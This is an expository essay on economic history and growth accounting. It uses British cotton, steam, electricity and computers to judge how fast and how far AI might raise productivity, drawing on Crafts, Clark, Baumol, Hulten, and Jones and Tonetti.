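Suppose that British workers are 1.5 times as productive as foreigners in cotton cloth, 1.2 times in cutlery and equally productive in soap, and that British wages are 1.1 times foreign wages. Britain therefore exports cloth and cutlery and imports soap. If only cotton improves, foreigners buy more British cloth, the mills hire more workers and wages rise, perhaps to 1.3 times the foreign level. British cutlery now costs more than foreign cutlery, so Britain starts to import it. If productivity doubles in every British trade, the advantages become 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0. Wages might rise to only 1.9 times the foreign level, so Britain starts to export soap too. So Britain exports fewer kinds of goods after narrow progress and more after broad progress. The cotton-only result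 requires foreigners to spend more on cloth in total. If they bought more cloth for the same money, the mills would not need extra workers and wages would not rise.

Temin used Ralph Davis's figures for British trade. The lecture slides give each group's percentage share of manufactured exports.

| Exports | 1794–96 | 1814–16 | 1834–36 | 1854–56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 18 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
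| Woollens | 27 | 21 | 17 | 15 |
| Iron | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| All other manufactures | 44 | 28 | 28 | 36 |

Around 1850 the last group included £4.7 million of linen, £1.2 million of silks and more than £5 million of hardware, cutlery, brass, copper and pewter, along with beer, glass, candles, hats, books, parasols and painters' colours. Imports were almost all food and raw materials, except for silks, watches and clocks, and a few cotton and wool articles. Temin concluded that the other manufacturing trades could not all have been backward, and that Crafts and Harley had underestimated productivity growth in them.

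### The food-import reply

Three years later, as *The Book of T* reports, Harley and Crafts answered with simulations in which Britain's need for foreign food raised its manufactured exports without widespread productivity growth. They used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that a computer solves to find the prices that balance supply and demand in every market of an economy at once. Britain's population was growing faster than its farmland, so each extra farm worker added less food than the one before. The country therefore had to buy food abroad and pay for it with manufactures of many kinds.

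A later version of the model can be used to test this reply. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014), in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, extended it from two regions to three and fitted it to the 1760s and the 1850s. In one run they raised Britain's labour and capital from their 1760s to their 1850s levels, but kept land and productivity unchanged. Farm output rose by less than 40%, and all manufacturing industries expanded to pay for imported food. Living standards fell by almost 20%. In another run they changed only productivity, letting each sector improve at its historical rate. Cotton output rose more than sevenfold, while the other textile trades shrank by over 15% even though their productivity was also growing quickly.

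The second run contains the squeeze that Temin described, and the first contains the opposing force that Harley and Crafts pointed to. Their argument also holds in Temin's model. A country that needs more foreign food must sell more abroad, which requires lower wages relative to those of its customers. In the example above, if British wages fell from 1.1 to 0.95 times the foreign level, Britain would begin to export soap without any improvement in soap-making. A long list of exports is therefore compatible with progress in only a few industries, as long as the population is growing fast enough on a fixed amount of land.

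That is enough to defeat the test, but some of Harley and Crafts's result comes from an assumption. Temin treated British and foreign soap as identical, so the cheaper producer takes the whole market. Harley and Crafts's simulations treat them as different products with their own buyers, which guarantees that Britain keeps exporting some of everything. Clark and colleagues use similar elasticities, with a value of 2 for textiles other than cotton and for the large "rest of the economy" sector. At that value, if British goods become 10% more expensive relative to foreign ones, their relative sales fall by only about 17%. Some such loyalty is realistic for hats and cutlery, but less so for candles. The three-region model also combines all the small trades with services in one sector, so it cannot show how many kinds of goods Britain would have exported.

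Another weakness of exports as evidence is that they depend on access to markets as well as on efficiency, which hurts Temin's case more than his opponents'. Berg and Hudson, in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills*, now attribute much of Britain's rise to its dominance of Atlantic trade, including the slave trade and the Caribbean plantations, which gave its makers of textiles and metalwares fast-growing markets in Africa and the Americas. A Birmingham metalworker with such customers could sell more every year without becoming more efficient. Temin's figures rule out an extreme version of the Crafts-Harley view, in which the smaller manufacturing trades were hopelessly behind foreign competitors, but they don't show how fast those trades were improving.

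### Patents and small improvements

Patenting grew far faster than national income. The government granted 297 patents in the 1770s, 675 in the 1790s, 1,545 in the 1820s and 4,654 in the 1840s, according to *Recapping the Malthusian World*. The number jumped to 17,596 in the 1850s, but much of the increase must reflect the reform of 1852, which made patents much cheaper. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, points out that until the 1830s it was doubtful whether the courts would uphold a patent, so some of the earlier growth may reflect greater trust in the law.

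These patent totals combine all trades, so a rush of patents on spinning and weaving machinery could produce the same curve as a burst of invention in every workshop. They are therefore better evidence that invention sped up than that it was widespread. But they probably miss most small improvements, such as a better file or a new way of finishing buttons, because patents were too expensive to be worth taking out for them. Berg (1994), in *Age of Manufactures, 1700-1820*, argues that early industry depended on tools, small machines and skilled workers as much as on steam.

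Crafts accepts that there were many such improvements, but thinks they explain why productivity grew so slowly, because even the famous inventions needed decades of tinkering before they brought widespread gains. Berg and Hudson give a similar timing, with productivity growth picking up about forty years after patenting did, but they disagree with Crafts over whether to call the earlier decades revolutionary. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that any test could settle this, since patents and cotton output grew rapidly while national income grew slowly.

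### When growth was concentrated

A reasonable estimate is that textiles, iron, steam and transport supplied 60% to 75% of productivity growth from 1780 to 1860. In Clark's table the figure is about two-thirds, from industries that employed only 17% of workers in 1861. The estimate is weakest for the small manufacturing trades, where it is calculated by subtraction, and stronger for most services. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, interprets Harley's results as showing very slow progress, at best, in services other than transport. Two of those services, distribution and domestic service, together employed more people in 1851 than textiles, metals and machine-making.

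Growth was most concentrated in a few industries before about 1830. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2024) puts efficiency growth close to zero before 1800, and estimates for the next thirty years range from about 0.2% to 0.5% a year. If cotton added its long-run average of at least 0.13 percentage points a year in those decades, it alone accounted for at least a quarter of the total. Growth then seems to have broadened. Railways spread, the share of miscellaneous manufactures in exports recovered from 28% to 36%, and Clark estimates that by 1860 efficiency was growing at rates typical of modern England or the United States.

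Cotton's share of productivity growth before 1830 was so large partly because the rest of the economy added so little. With AI, software and research might likewise come to account for most US productivity growth while the national rate hardly changed, so a rising share would not be a sign that an economic takeoff had begun.

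## Why steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise total productivity

A steam engine can drain a mine, drive a mill or pull a train, so it could in principle raise productivity across much of the economy, while a better spinning machine mainly helps spinners and the people who buy their yarn. Economists call an invention like the steam engine a general-purpose technology, meaning one that starts out crude and improves for decades, spreads to many uses, and makes other inventions worthwhile. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists expect AI to join them. But steam did not noticeably raise British productivity growth until after 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

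### How a new technology reaches the national total

A new technology can raise output per worker in three ways. Its makers may become more productive, making more engines or computer chips with the same labour and capital. Firms elsewhere may buy the equipment, which gives each of their workers more capital to work with and is known as capital deepening. Those firms may also reorganise their work around the equipment and produce more with the same labour and capital, which raises TFP in industries that make no engines or chips.

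Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, devised a form of growth accounting that measures how much computers add by the first two of these routes. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied their method to Britain. In simplified form:

growth of output per worker = (new equipment's share of income × growth of that equipment per worker) + (its makers' share of output × growth of their TFP) + everything else

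A technology can spread very fast and still add almost nothing to total productivity while its share of the economy is tiny, as cotton did in its early years. Gains from reorganising work around the technology are counted under "everything else", along with unrelated progress. Economists need separate evidence to identify these gains, and that evidence is the weakest part of the record.

### Steam before and after high pressure

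Crafts calculated what stationary engines and railways added to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam horsepower per worker grew at similar rates in 1760–1800 (4.3% a year) and 1850–70 (5.2% a year). But income from engines was only about 0.1% of national income in the earlier period, so their spread added just 0.004 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker (0.001 × 4.3%). In the later period the share was 1.2%, and the contribution was 0.06 points (0.012 × 5.2%). Cheaper steam power added about as much again in each period.

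Steam engines were rare because water power was cheaper for most users. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power. Steam matched water only around 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. As late as 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms, shops and offices used hardly any.

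The early engines also burned a great deal of coal. A Watt engine needed 12.5 lb for work that had taken earlier engines about 30 lb, but progress then stalled. A mill owner near Manchester, where coal was cheap, paid about £20 a year for each horsepower in 1800 and the same in 1830. Steam at higher pressure does more work per pound of coal, but it needs stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines used Arthur Woolf's high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there, but such engines made economic sense in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. By mid-century, high-pressure engines used about 5 lb of coal for the same work. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

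Railways had an effect sooner. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the network was worth about 30% of a year's GDP. Investors put so much money into the network so quickly that railways supplied most of steam's contribution to productivity growth between 1830 and 1870. Even so, steam at its height accounted for perhaps a third of the growth in British output per worker.

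These figures leave out reorganisation. There was probably little of it before 1850. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann found that inventors had first designed all the major textile machines for other sources of power, and the railways served industrial towns that had already grown up around canals. Later, smoother-running engines and cheap steamship freight probably helped factories to grow and specialise, so the real peak in steam's contribution may have been higher than Crafts estimated. The date of the peak is also uncertain. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) revises the figures to 0.30 points a year for 1830–70 and 0.31 for 1870–1910, so steam's contribution levelled off instead of falling. The figure for the years before 1830 remains close to zero.

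Growth accounting also counts everything that engines earned as part of steam's contribution, although their owners would otherwise have invested the money they spent on engines in something else. A stricter test is how much poorer Britain would have been without the invention. In an earlier paper, Crafts cites von Tunzelmann's estimate that national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. Crafts thought most economists would put the true effect between the two measures, and both are tiny before 1830.

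### Factories rebuilt around the motor

Thomas Edison began supplying electricity in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. In 1990 David used this history to explain why computers had done little for measured productivity.

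In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Machines therefore had to stand in rows along the shaft, often on several floors, even when another layout would have suited the work better. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the building. Most of the gain came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials more easily. They also needed less capital for the same output. But these changes required a new factory, and an owner with a sound building and a working engine had little reason to abandon either. American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s.

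David estimated the gains from reorganisation by comparing industries, and found that those that added more electric motors in the 1920s also had a larger rise in TFP growth compared with the previous period. Crafts and Woltjer put electricity's contribution at 0.10 percentage points a year in 1899–1919. For 1919–29 they put it at 0.14 points without the gains from reorganisation and 0.37 with them, so well over half of the later figure depends on David's comparison. That comparison may overstate the motors' effect, because well-run, expanding industries were probably quicker both to buy motors and to improve in other ways.

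TFP in American electric utilities grew by 5.0% a year between 1899 and 1941, faster than in any other industry, but this accounted for only about 5% of national TFP growth because utilities were a small part of the economy.

### Solow's remark and the revival of the 1990s

In 1987 Robert Solow, whose method underlies modern growth accounting, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers for two decades, yet American productivity growth had slowed. Economists called this the Solow paradox.

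*Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002) shows where growth in output per hour came from before and after the revival that followed. Information technology (IT) here means computers, software, communications equipment and the chips inside them. The figures are percentage points a year for US business outside farming and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
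|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| TFP of IT makers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| TFP in all other industries | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Other capital and a more skilled workforce | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| **Growth of output per hour** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

IT was already contributing half of all growth in the years Solow was writing about, and total growth looked poor because the other sources were so weak. Even in 1974–90, IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year, well above steam's peak. Crafts therefore suggested that the real paradox was why people had expected so much of computers so soon. Part of the gap between steam and computers comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts's rough correction would reduce computers' contribution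 by a little under 0.2 points, which still leaves it above steam's.

In the late 1990s, chip makers' sales equaled 0.91% of the economy's output and computer makers' sales 1.32%. Together they contributed 0.61 of the 0.99 percentage points of annual TFP growth, more than 60%. Chip makers contributed 0.42 points, which implies that their own TFP grew by about 45% a year. Oliner and Sichel inferred these rates from the fall in chip prices relative to other prices, much as Clark did for British textiles. Shrinking profit margins could also have made chips cheaper, but they seem to explain little of the fall. Intel's prices fell by an average of 24.5% a quarter in 1993–99, and by 21% after adjusting for margins.

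The spread of chips and computers to other firms added even more, 1.02 points a year. Gains from reorganisation barely show up before 2001. TFP growth outside the IT industries rose by only 0.06 points between the early and the late 1990s, though the 2001 recession probably held the later figure down.

Productivity growth accelerated for several years after 2000, even though investment in IT fell sharply and many analysts expected productivity growth to fall with it. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that the main cause was faster TFP growth outside the IT industries. This would fit a delay in which firms bought computers in the 1990s and then learned to use them well, as factory owners had done with motors. But two of the paper's other findings count against that explanation. Industries that had bought more IT equipment saw larger changes in productivity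 growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000. And the industries whose profits had fallen most tended to make the largest productivity gains, which suggests that some of the growth came from one-off cost-cutting.

In either case the boost was temporary. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that IT contributed 1.50 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 but only 0.64 in 2004–12, less than before the revival.

### The J-curve

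Some of the delay may be a measurement error. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern it produces the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and then rises. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, explains the mechanism by comparing two ways a company could spend $100 million. If it builds a factory, statisticians count the money as investment, which is part of national output. If it redesigns its business around AI and retrains its staff, they count much of the money as a running cost instead.

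Suppose a firm of 100 people makes goods worth $10 million a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new system. Measured output falls to $9 million, so output per person drops by 10%, although the ten have created something of lasting value. The next year they return to production and the firm makes $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, but the firm is only 10% more productive than when it began. Part of that 10% is the return on the redesign, an investment left out of the statistics.

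Oliner and colleagues tested this idea on the 1990s by estimating how much firms had invested in unrecorded assets of this kind. With that investment included, estimated productivity growth is higher than in the published data for 1995–2000 and lower after 2000. Both changes are in the direction the J-curve implies.

However, the J-curve can explain only a limited amount of unmeasured growth. If unrecorded investment grew from 1% to 3% of output over four years, official figures would understate growth by about half a percentage point a year, and the understatement would stop once the share stopped rising. For official figures to miss ten percentage points of annual growth, unrecorded investment would have to increase by about a tenth of national output every year. The J-curve could therefore explain why official figures miss modest gains from AI, but not why they would miss an economic takeoff.

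### Whether the wait is getting shorter

Crafts concluded from these cases that each technology took less time to raise productivity than the one before. This pattern depends on the start date chosen for each technology and on how large a gain is required. The table sets the threshold at a contribution of 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker or per hour, using Crafts's 2003 estimates for steam and Crafts and Woltjer's for electricity and computers.

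| Technology | Start | Period when it first passed 0.3 points | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | about 80 years |
| Electricity, United States | New York supply, 1882 | 1919–29 | about 40 years |
| Computers, United States | microchip, 1959 | 1974–95 or earlier | 15 to 35 years |

The order is probably right, but the lengths of the delays are rough. Steam engines had been pumping out mines for decades before Watt, and companies were selling computers before the microchip, so the starting dates are debatable. Electricity passes the threshold only if David's reorganisation gains are included, and Crafts's estimates for steam leave such gains out. Three cases are also very few for inferring a trend.

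Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, still expected AI to follow the pattern. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts's reasons were that rich countries now have better science, spend more on research and have financial markets that fund new technology more readily. Machine-learning systems also improve as they learn. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, agrees that AI's effects should arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies, but doubts that they will be as spectacular as some enthusiasts hope. The historical record gives some support to that doubt, since the largest contribution in any of these estimates is computers' 1.5 points a year, and explosive growth would need nearly twenty times as much.

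Falling prices are a strong reason to expect a shorter wait for AI to raise productivity. The cost of a horsepower of steam fell about fivefold between 1830 and 1910. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about fifty times as much computing. The cost of computing power therefore fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years. They add that, through 2024, better methods halved the cost of training an AI model of a given size roughly every eight months.

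### How widely and how deeply firms use AI

AI has also reached users far faster than electricity did. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. Eighteen years after Edison first supplied electricity, electric motors still provided less than a twentieth of factory power. AI could spread more easily because workers could use it on computers and phones they already owned, while a factory owner had to buy motors and wire the building.

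Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey, designed to represent all firms, in which about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025 the figure was 88%, but its respondents included many large corporations. The two figures are compatible if large firms are far more likely to use AI than small ones. Most firms are small, so the 17% probably employ a much larger share of workers.

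Few people use AI intensively. At the end of 2025, 13% of workers used it daily, and in a Pew survey in September 2025, 21% said they did at least some of their work with it. Use is also concentrated in the information sector, which includes most software companies. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in that sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across the whole economy.

Much of this use resembles the factories that swapped a steam engine for one large motor. Sytsma cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-service workers resolve 14% more issues an hour. The gain was useful, but the job otherwise stayed the same. Programming has changed more, because programmers now hand whole tasks, such as finding errors and running tests, to AI agents that edit the files themselves.

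AI may also speed up the reorganisation, which was the slow part for electricity. An AI agent can write the software that connects a firm's old systems or draft its new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not help to redesign a factory. But some obstacles are outside a firm's control. Two case studies co-authored by Baily found that companies in information, healthcare, finance and electricity supply were experimenting with AI to cut costs, but that regulation, shortages of skilled staff and the expense of adoption often held them back. Some of their projects had also disappointed. Delays as long as those of steam and electricity are most likely to recur in heavily regulated industries such as healthcare and electricity supply, where an AI agent could redesign the work in weeks but approval and new equipment may take years.

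## What a breakthrough in a small sector can add to the total

Even a technology that spread overnight could add only a limited amount to output if it improved a small part of the economy. If AI made software free tomorrow, and every hospital, farm and building firm could use as much as it wanted, the gain would depend on software's share of the economy today and on how that share changed as the price fell.

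### Hulten's theorem

Growth accounting weights each industry's productivity growth by the industry's size. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this is correct if markets are competitive and the productivity gain is small:

growth of the economy's TFP = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth of the industry's TFP

Hulten's theorem weights a sector by its sales relative to GDP, while a sector's share of GDP is its value added. Both weights give the same answer if each is multiplied by the matching measure of productivity growth. Suppose bakers sell $20 billion of bread a year in an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion, and spend half of their sales revenue on flour and fuel. They then learn to bake 1% more bread from the same flour, fuel, ovens and hours. The extra bread is worth $0.2 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, which equals the 2% sales weight times 1%. The bakers' value-added weight is 1%, but their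 value added rises by 2%, from $10 billion to $10.2 billion, so the result is again 0.02%.

Hulten's theorem works for small gains because the price of a loaf shows what one more loaf is worth to a buyer. It fails for large gains because the millionth extra loaf is worth much less than the first. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) illustrates this with Walmart and the electricity industry, each of which has sales of about 4% of American GDP. By the theorem, the same loss of productivity in either would reduce GDP by the same amount. But a large loss in electricity would do more harm, because Walmart's customers can go to another shop, while factories and hospitals have no substitute for electricity.

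A better approximation multiplies the productivity change by the average of the industry's share before and after. When oil became scarce in the 1970s, its price rose so much that its share of world spending jumped. Using the starting share alone, Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.23%. Including the rise in the share increases the estimated loss to 0.61%.

If an industry's share of the economy shrinks as its productivity rises, each further gain adds less to total growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such shifts towards slowly improving industries reduced American TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

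The table shows how far the two calculations can differ for a sector that starts with 2% of income, if nothing else in the economy changes. It uses the formula with X and Z from the introduction to the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is one, the sector's share of income stays constant, so Hulten's rule is exact.

| Rise in the sector's output | Gain in total output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
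|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 100 times | 2.0% | 9.6% | 39% |
| Without limit | 2.04% | no limit | no limit |

If the sector's output doubles, the elasticity of substitution makes little difference to the gain in total output. If the sector's output rises a hundredfold, the gain is about twenty times as large at an elasticity of two as at 0.5. By then the sector's share of income has grown to 17% at an elasticity of two and fallen to 0.02% at 0.5.

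### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, the economist William Baumol (1967) worked out how a sector's shrinking share of the economy affects growth over time. He divided the economy into two kinds of work. In manufacturing, labour is a means to an end, and people buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it. In teaching or live music, the labour is the product itself. A half-hour quintet takes five musicians two and a half hours of work in total, and playing it faster would not please the audience.

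Baumol's model leaves out every cost except labour. Output per worker stays constant in the slow sector and grows at a rate *r* in the fast one:

slow output = a × (slow workers)

fast output = b × (fast workers) × e^(rt)

Workers can change jobs, so both sectors must pay the same wage, and Baumol assumed that this wage rises as fast as productivity in the fast sector. The cost of making an air conditioner in the fast sector therefore stays the same, because output per worker rises as fast as the wage. Output per worker doesn't grow in the slow sector, so the cost of a concert rises at the rate *r* forever.

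The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they keep splitting their spending in the same proportions, they buy fewer and fewer concerts relative to air conditioners. Baumol thought this was already happening to theatres, fine restaurants and stately homes. If they insist on the same ratio of concerts to air conditioners, workers have to move into the slow sector to keep up, and the economy's growth rate becomes

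growth = r ÷ (1 + K·e^(rt))

where *K* is the number of slow workers per fast worker at the start. Suppose half the workforce begins in each sector and productivity in the fast sector grows by 4% a year. Total output grows by 2% at first. After 35 years, 80% of workers are in the slow sector and growth is 0.8%. After 70 years, the figures are 94% and 0.2%. Total output can never more than double, because in the end almost everybody works in the slow sector, which then produces twice what half the workforce produced.

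Baumol's own examples cast doubt on his belief that the nature of the work largely determines whether an activity belongs to the fast or the slow sector. He put retailing in the slow sector, but in the industry data that Jones and Tonetti use, TFP in American shops grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing. Coey (2025), in a blog post on AI and the Baumol effect, adds that recordings have become a fairly good substitute for live music, and that the incentive to invent such substitutes grows as the slow sector becomes more expensive. Baumol had made the same point about the mass media, but he treated it as an exception.

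Coey also warns against reading slow growth as a lack of progress. Coey's version of the model has two products, houses and computer code. Code becomes so abundant that its price collapses. It then hardly counts in GDP growth, which falls to zero, yet people could still be much richer. Coey cites William Nordhaus's work on lighting, which became enormously better and cheaper with little effect on measured GDP. But in the simplest version of Coey's model, where every house needs a fixed amount of code, people end up exactly twice as well off. The gain can be larger only if people can use code in place of other things, or if the statistics miss much of the benefit, as they did with lighting.

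### The gain from infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer the economy would be if some of its tasks cost nothing at all. Let X be the output of those tasks and Z the output of everything else, and combine them with the same formula as before:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), and when it is below one, X^ρ falls to zero as X grows without limit. What remains is

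new Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·Z

In a competitive economy, the share of income that Z earned before the change was

1 − s = (1 − a)·(Z ÷ old Y)^ρ

where *s* is the share earned by the tasks that become free. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ turns the right-hand side into new Y divided by old Y. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ),

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The weight *a* no longer appears, so the calculation depends only on the share and the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which has a share of about 2%, and to all cognitive work that a person could do on a computer, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

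| Elasticity σ | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive work (s = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred elasticity is 0.3. They give the gain from cognitive work as a factor of 1.18, though the exact figure is 1.19. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make people only 2% richer.

The 2% share is rough because it comes from the publishing industry, which includes books and newspapers as well as software, and it leaves out programmers who work for banks and carmakers. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain, but the gain would still be small. The elasticity matters more when the share is large. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article, also reports a 19% gain, but from cognitive labour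 that makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% at an elasticity of about 0.2, and 35% at 0.3.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula keeps Z fixed, which in effect assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over stop working and that their offices and computers go unused. If these people and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place, Z would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent in the formula would be 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ). With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work would rise from 19% to 78%.

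The true figure probably lies between the two, because a former accountant would not immediately match an experienced nurse or plumber. Spread over ten years, a 19% gain adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American rate. A 78% gain adds about 6 points, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is only a fifth of the rate that defines explosive growth.

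The formula also allows no new investment, although a richer economy would save more and build more machines. It includes no new products, and it keeps the set of automated tasks fixed, so software never takes over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as a warm-up for a larger model, in which automation keeps spreading and better technology speeds up research. The small gain from free software therefore limits what cheaper software can do in its present uses, but not what AI could do by replacing other work or inventing new things.

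### Why computers' share of income fell

The results so far depend on the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite one of the two main sources of evidence that it is low, studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. The average elasticity across many of these studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They regard these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms also find new tasks to automate when wages rise, which makes labour look easier to replace than it would if the list of automated tasks stayed the same.

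Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. If buyers could easily substitute computing for other things, they should be spending much more of their income on it now that it is so cheap. Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but then fell to 3.0%. They note that an elasticity of substitution below one would produce this result.

The direction of the change supports them, but its size fits an elasticity of 0.3 less well. When a product gets cheaper, its share relative to the rest of the economy changes in proportion to its price raised to the power of one minus the elasticity. The graphics chips that Baily and colleagues compared became nearly sixty times cheaper per calculation in 17 years. Suppose that computers in general became only ten times cheaper after 2000. With an elasticity of 0.3, their share should have fallen to about a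 fifth of its peak, or 0.9%. The actual share was 3.0%, which the price fall alone would produce only if the elasticity were about 0.84.

Jones and Tonetti's explanation for this gap is that firms kept finding new uses for computers, which pushed the share up while falling prices pushed it down. If that is right, the elasticity could still be low, but the formula's assumption of a fixed list of tasks would be badly wrong over a couple of decades. If the list of uses hardly changed, the elasticity must be much closer to one. At an elasticity of 0.84, free software would raise output by 11% instead of 0.9%. In both cases, the gain over a couple of decades would be larger than the simple calculation suggests.

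### Why cotton's share of income rose

British cotton, by contrast, grew as a share of the economy. At Clark's rate of 2.5% a year for textile productivity, the price of cloth fell by about 86% over the eighty years from the 1770s to the 1850s, relative to the wages and other input prices that mills paid. Raw cotton imports rose about 180-fold over the same period. If cloth output rose as fast as those imports, its value at these lower prices rose about 25-fold. At Crafts's 2019 growth rates, national output rose about fourfold, so cotton's share of the economy became roughly six times as large.

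This calculation is rough because Clark's figure covers all textiles and raw cotton is an imperfect guide to the value the mills added. Other evidence also suggests a steep rise. MacPherson estimated that cotton was a tiny industry in 1783, and by the 1830s it was the largest manufactured export. A sixfold rise in share while prices fell to about a seventh of their old level implies an elasticity of nearly two.

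Exports were a large part of the reason. British families could wear only so many shirts, but Britain's mills could take customers from spinners and weavers in other countries, who made very similar cloth. Baqaee and Farhi find the same contrast within modern economies, where firms in the same industry are easy to substitute for one another but whole industries are hard to substitute. An industry that sells to the world from a single country is in much the same position as a firm, and can keep gaining customers long after people at home have bought as much as they want.

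British cotton is therefore a better precedent for the country that leads in AI than for the world. An American software industry that became much more productive could take business from foreign competitors, and its share of the American economy could rise for years. The world as a whole has no foreign customers, so forecasts of explosive growth in world output depend on AI replacing other kinds of work, such as legal advice or teaching, and not just other countries' software. Selling abroad also gives away part of the gain, because when competition pushes the price of cloth down as fast as the cost of making it falls, foreign buyers get the savings on exported cloth.

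### Forecasts that multiply a share by a saving

The best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects use Hulten's rule directly. The economist Daron Acemoglu's method needs only the share of economic activity that AI affects and the costs that firms save by using it, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, extended the method to 65 American industries and got up to 0.9 points.

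Differences in the assumed savings cannot explain most of this gap. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI makes people 30% more productive at the tasks it can help with, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. They based this on seven studies of programmers, writers, consultants and customer-service staff. The average improvement was 37%, or 31% without the studies of programming. They consider 30% cautious because some of the studies measured time saved rather than output. A writer who takes 40% less time on each piece can complete 67% more work in the same time, and converting all the results in this way raises the average to 57%.

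Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how much of the economy AI will improve. For each forecast, the table shows what share of the economy would have to become 30% more productive within ten years to produce the forecast growth. *Miracle or Myth?* is an earlier OECD paper in the same series of estimates.

| Forecast | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Total after ten years | Share of the economy with a 30% gain |
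|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 | under 1% | about 3% or less |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6.2% | 8–21% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 7.2% | 24% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 | up to 9.4% | up to 31% |

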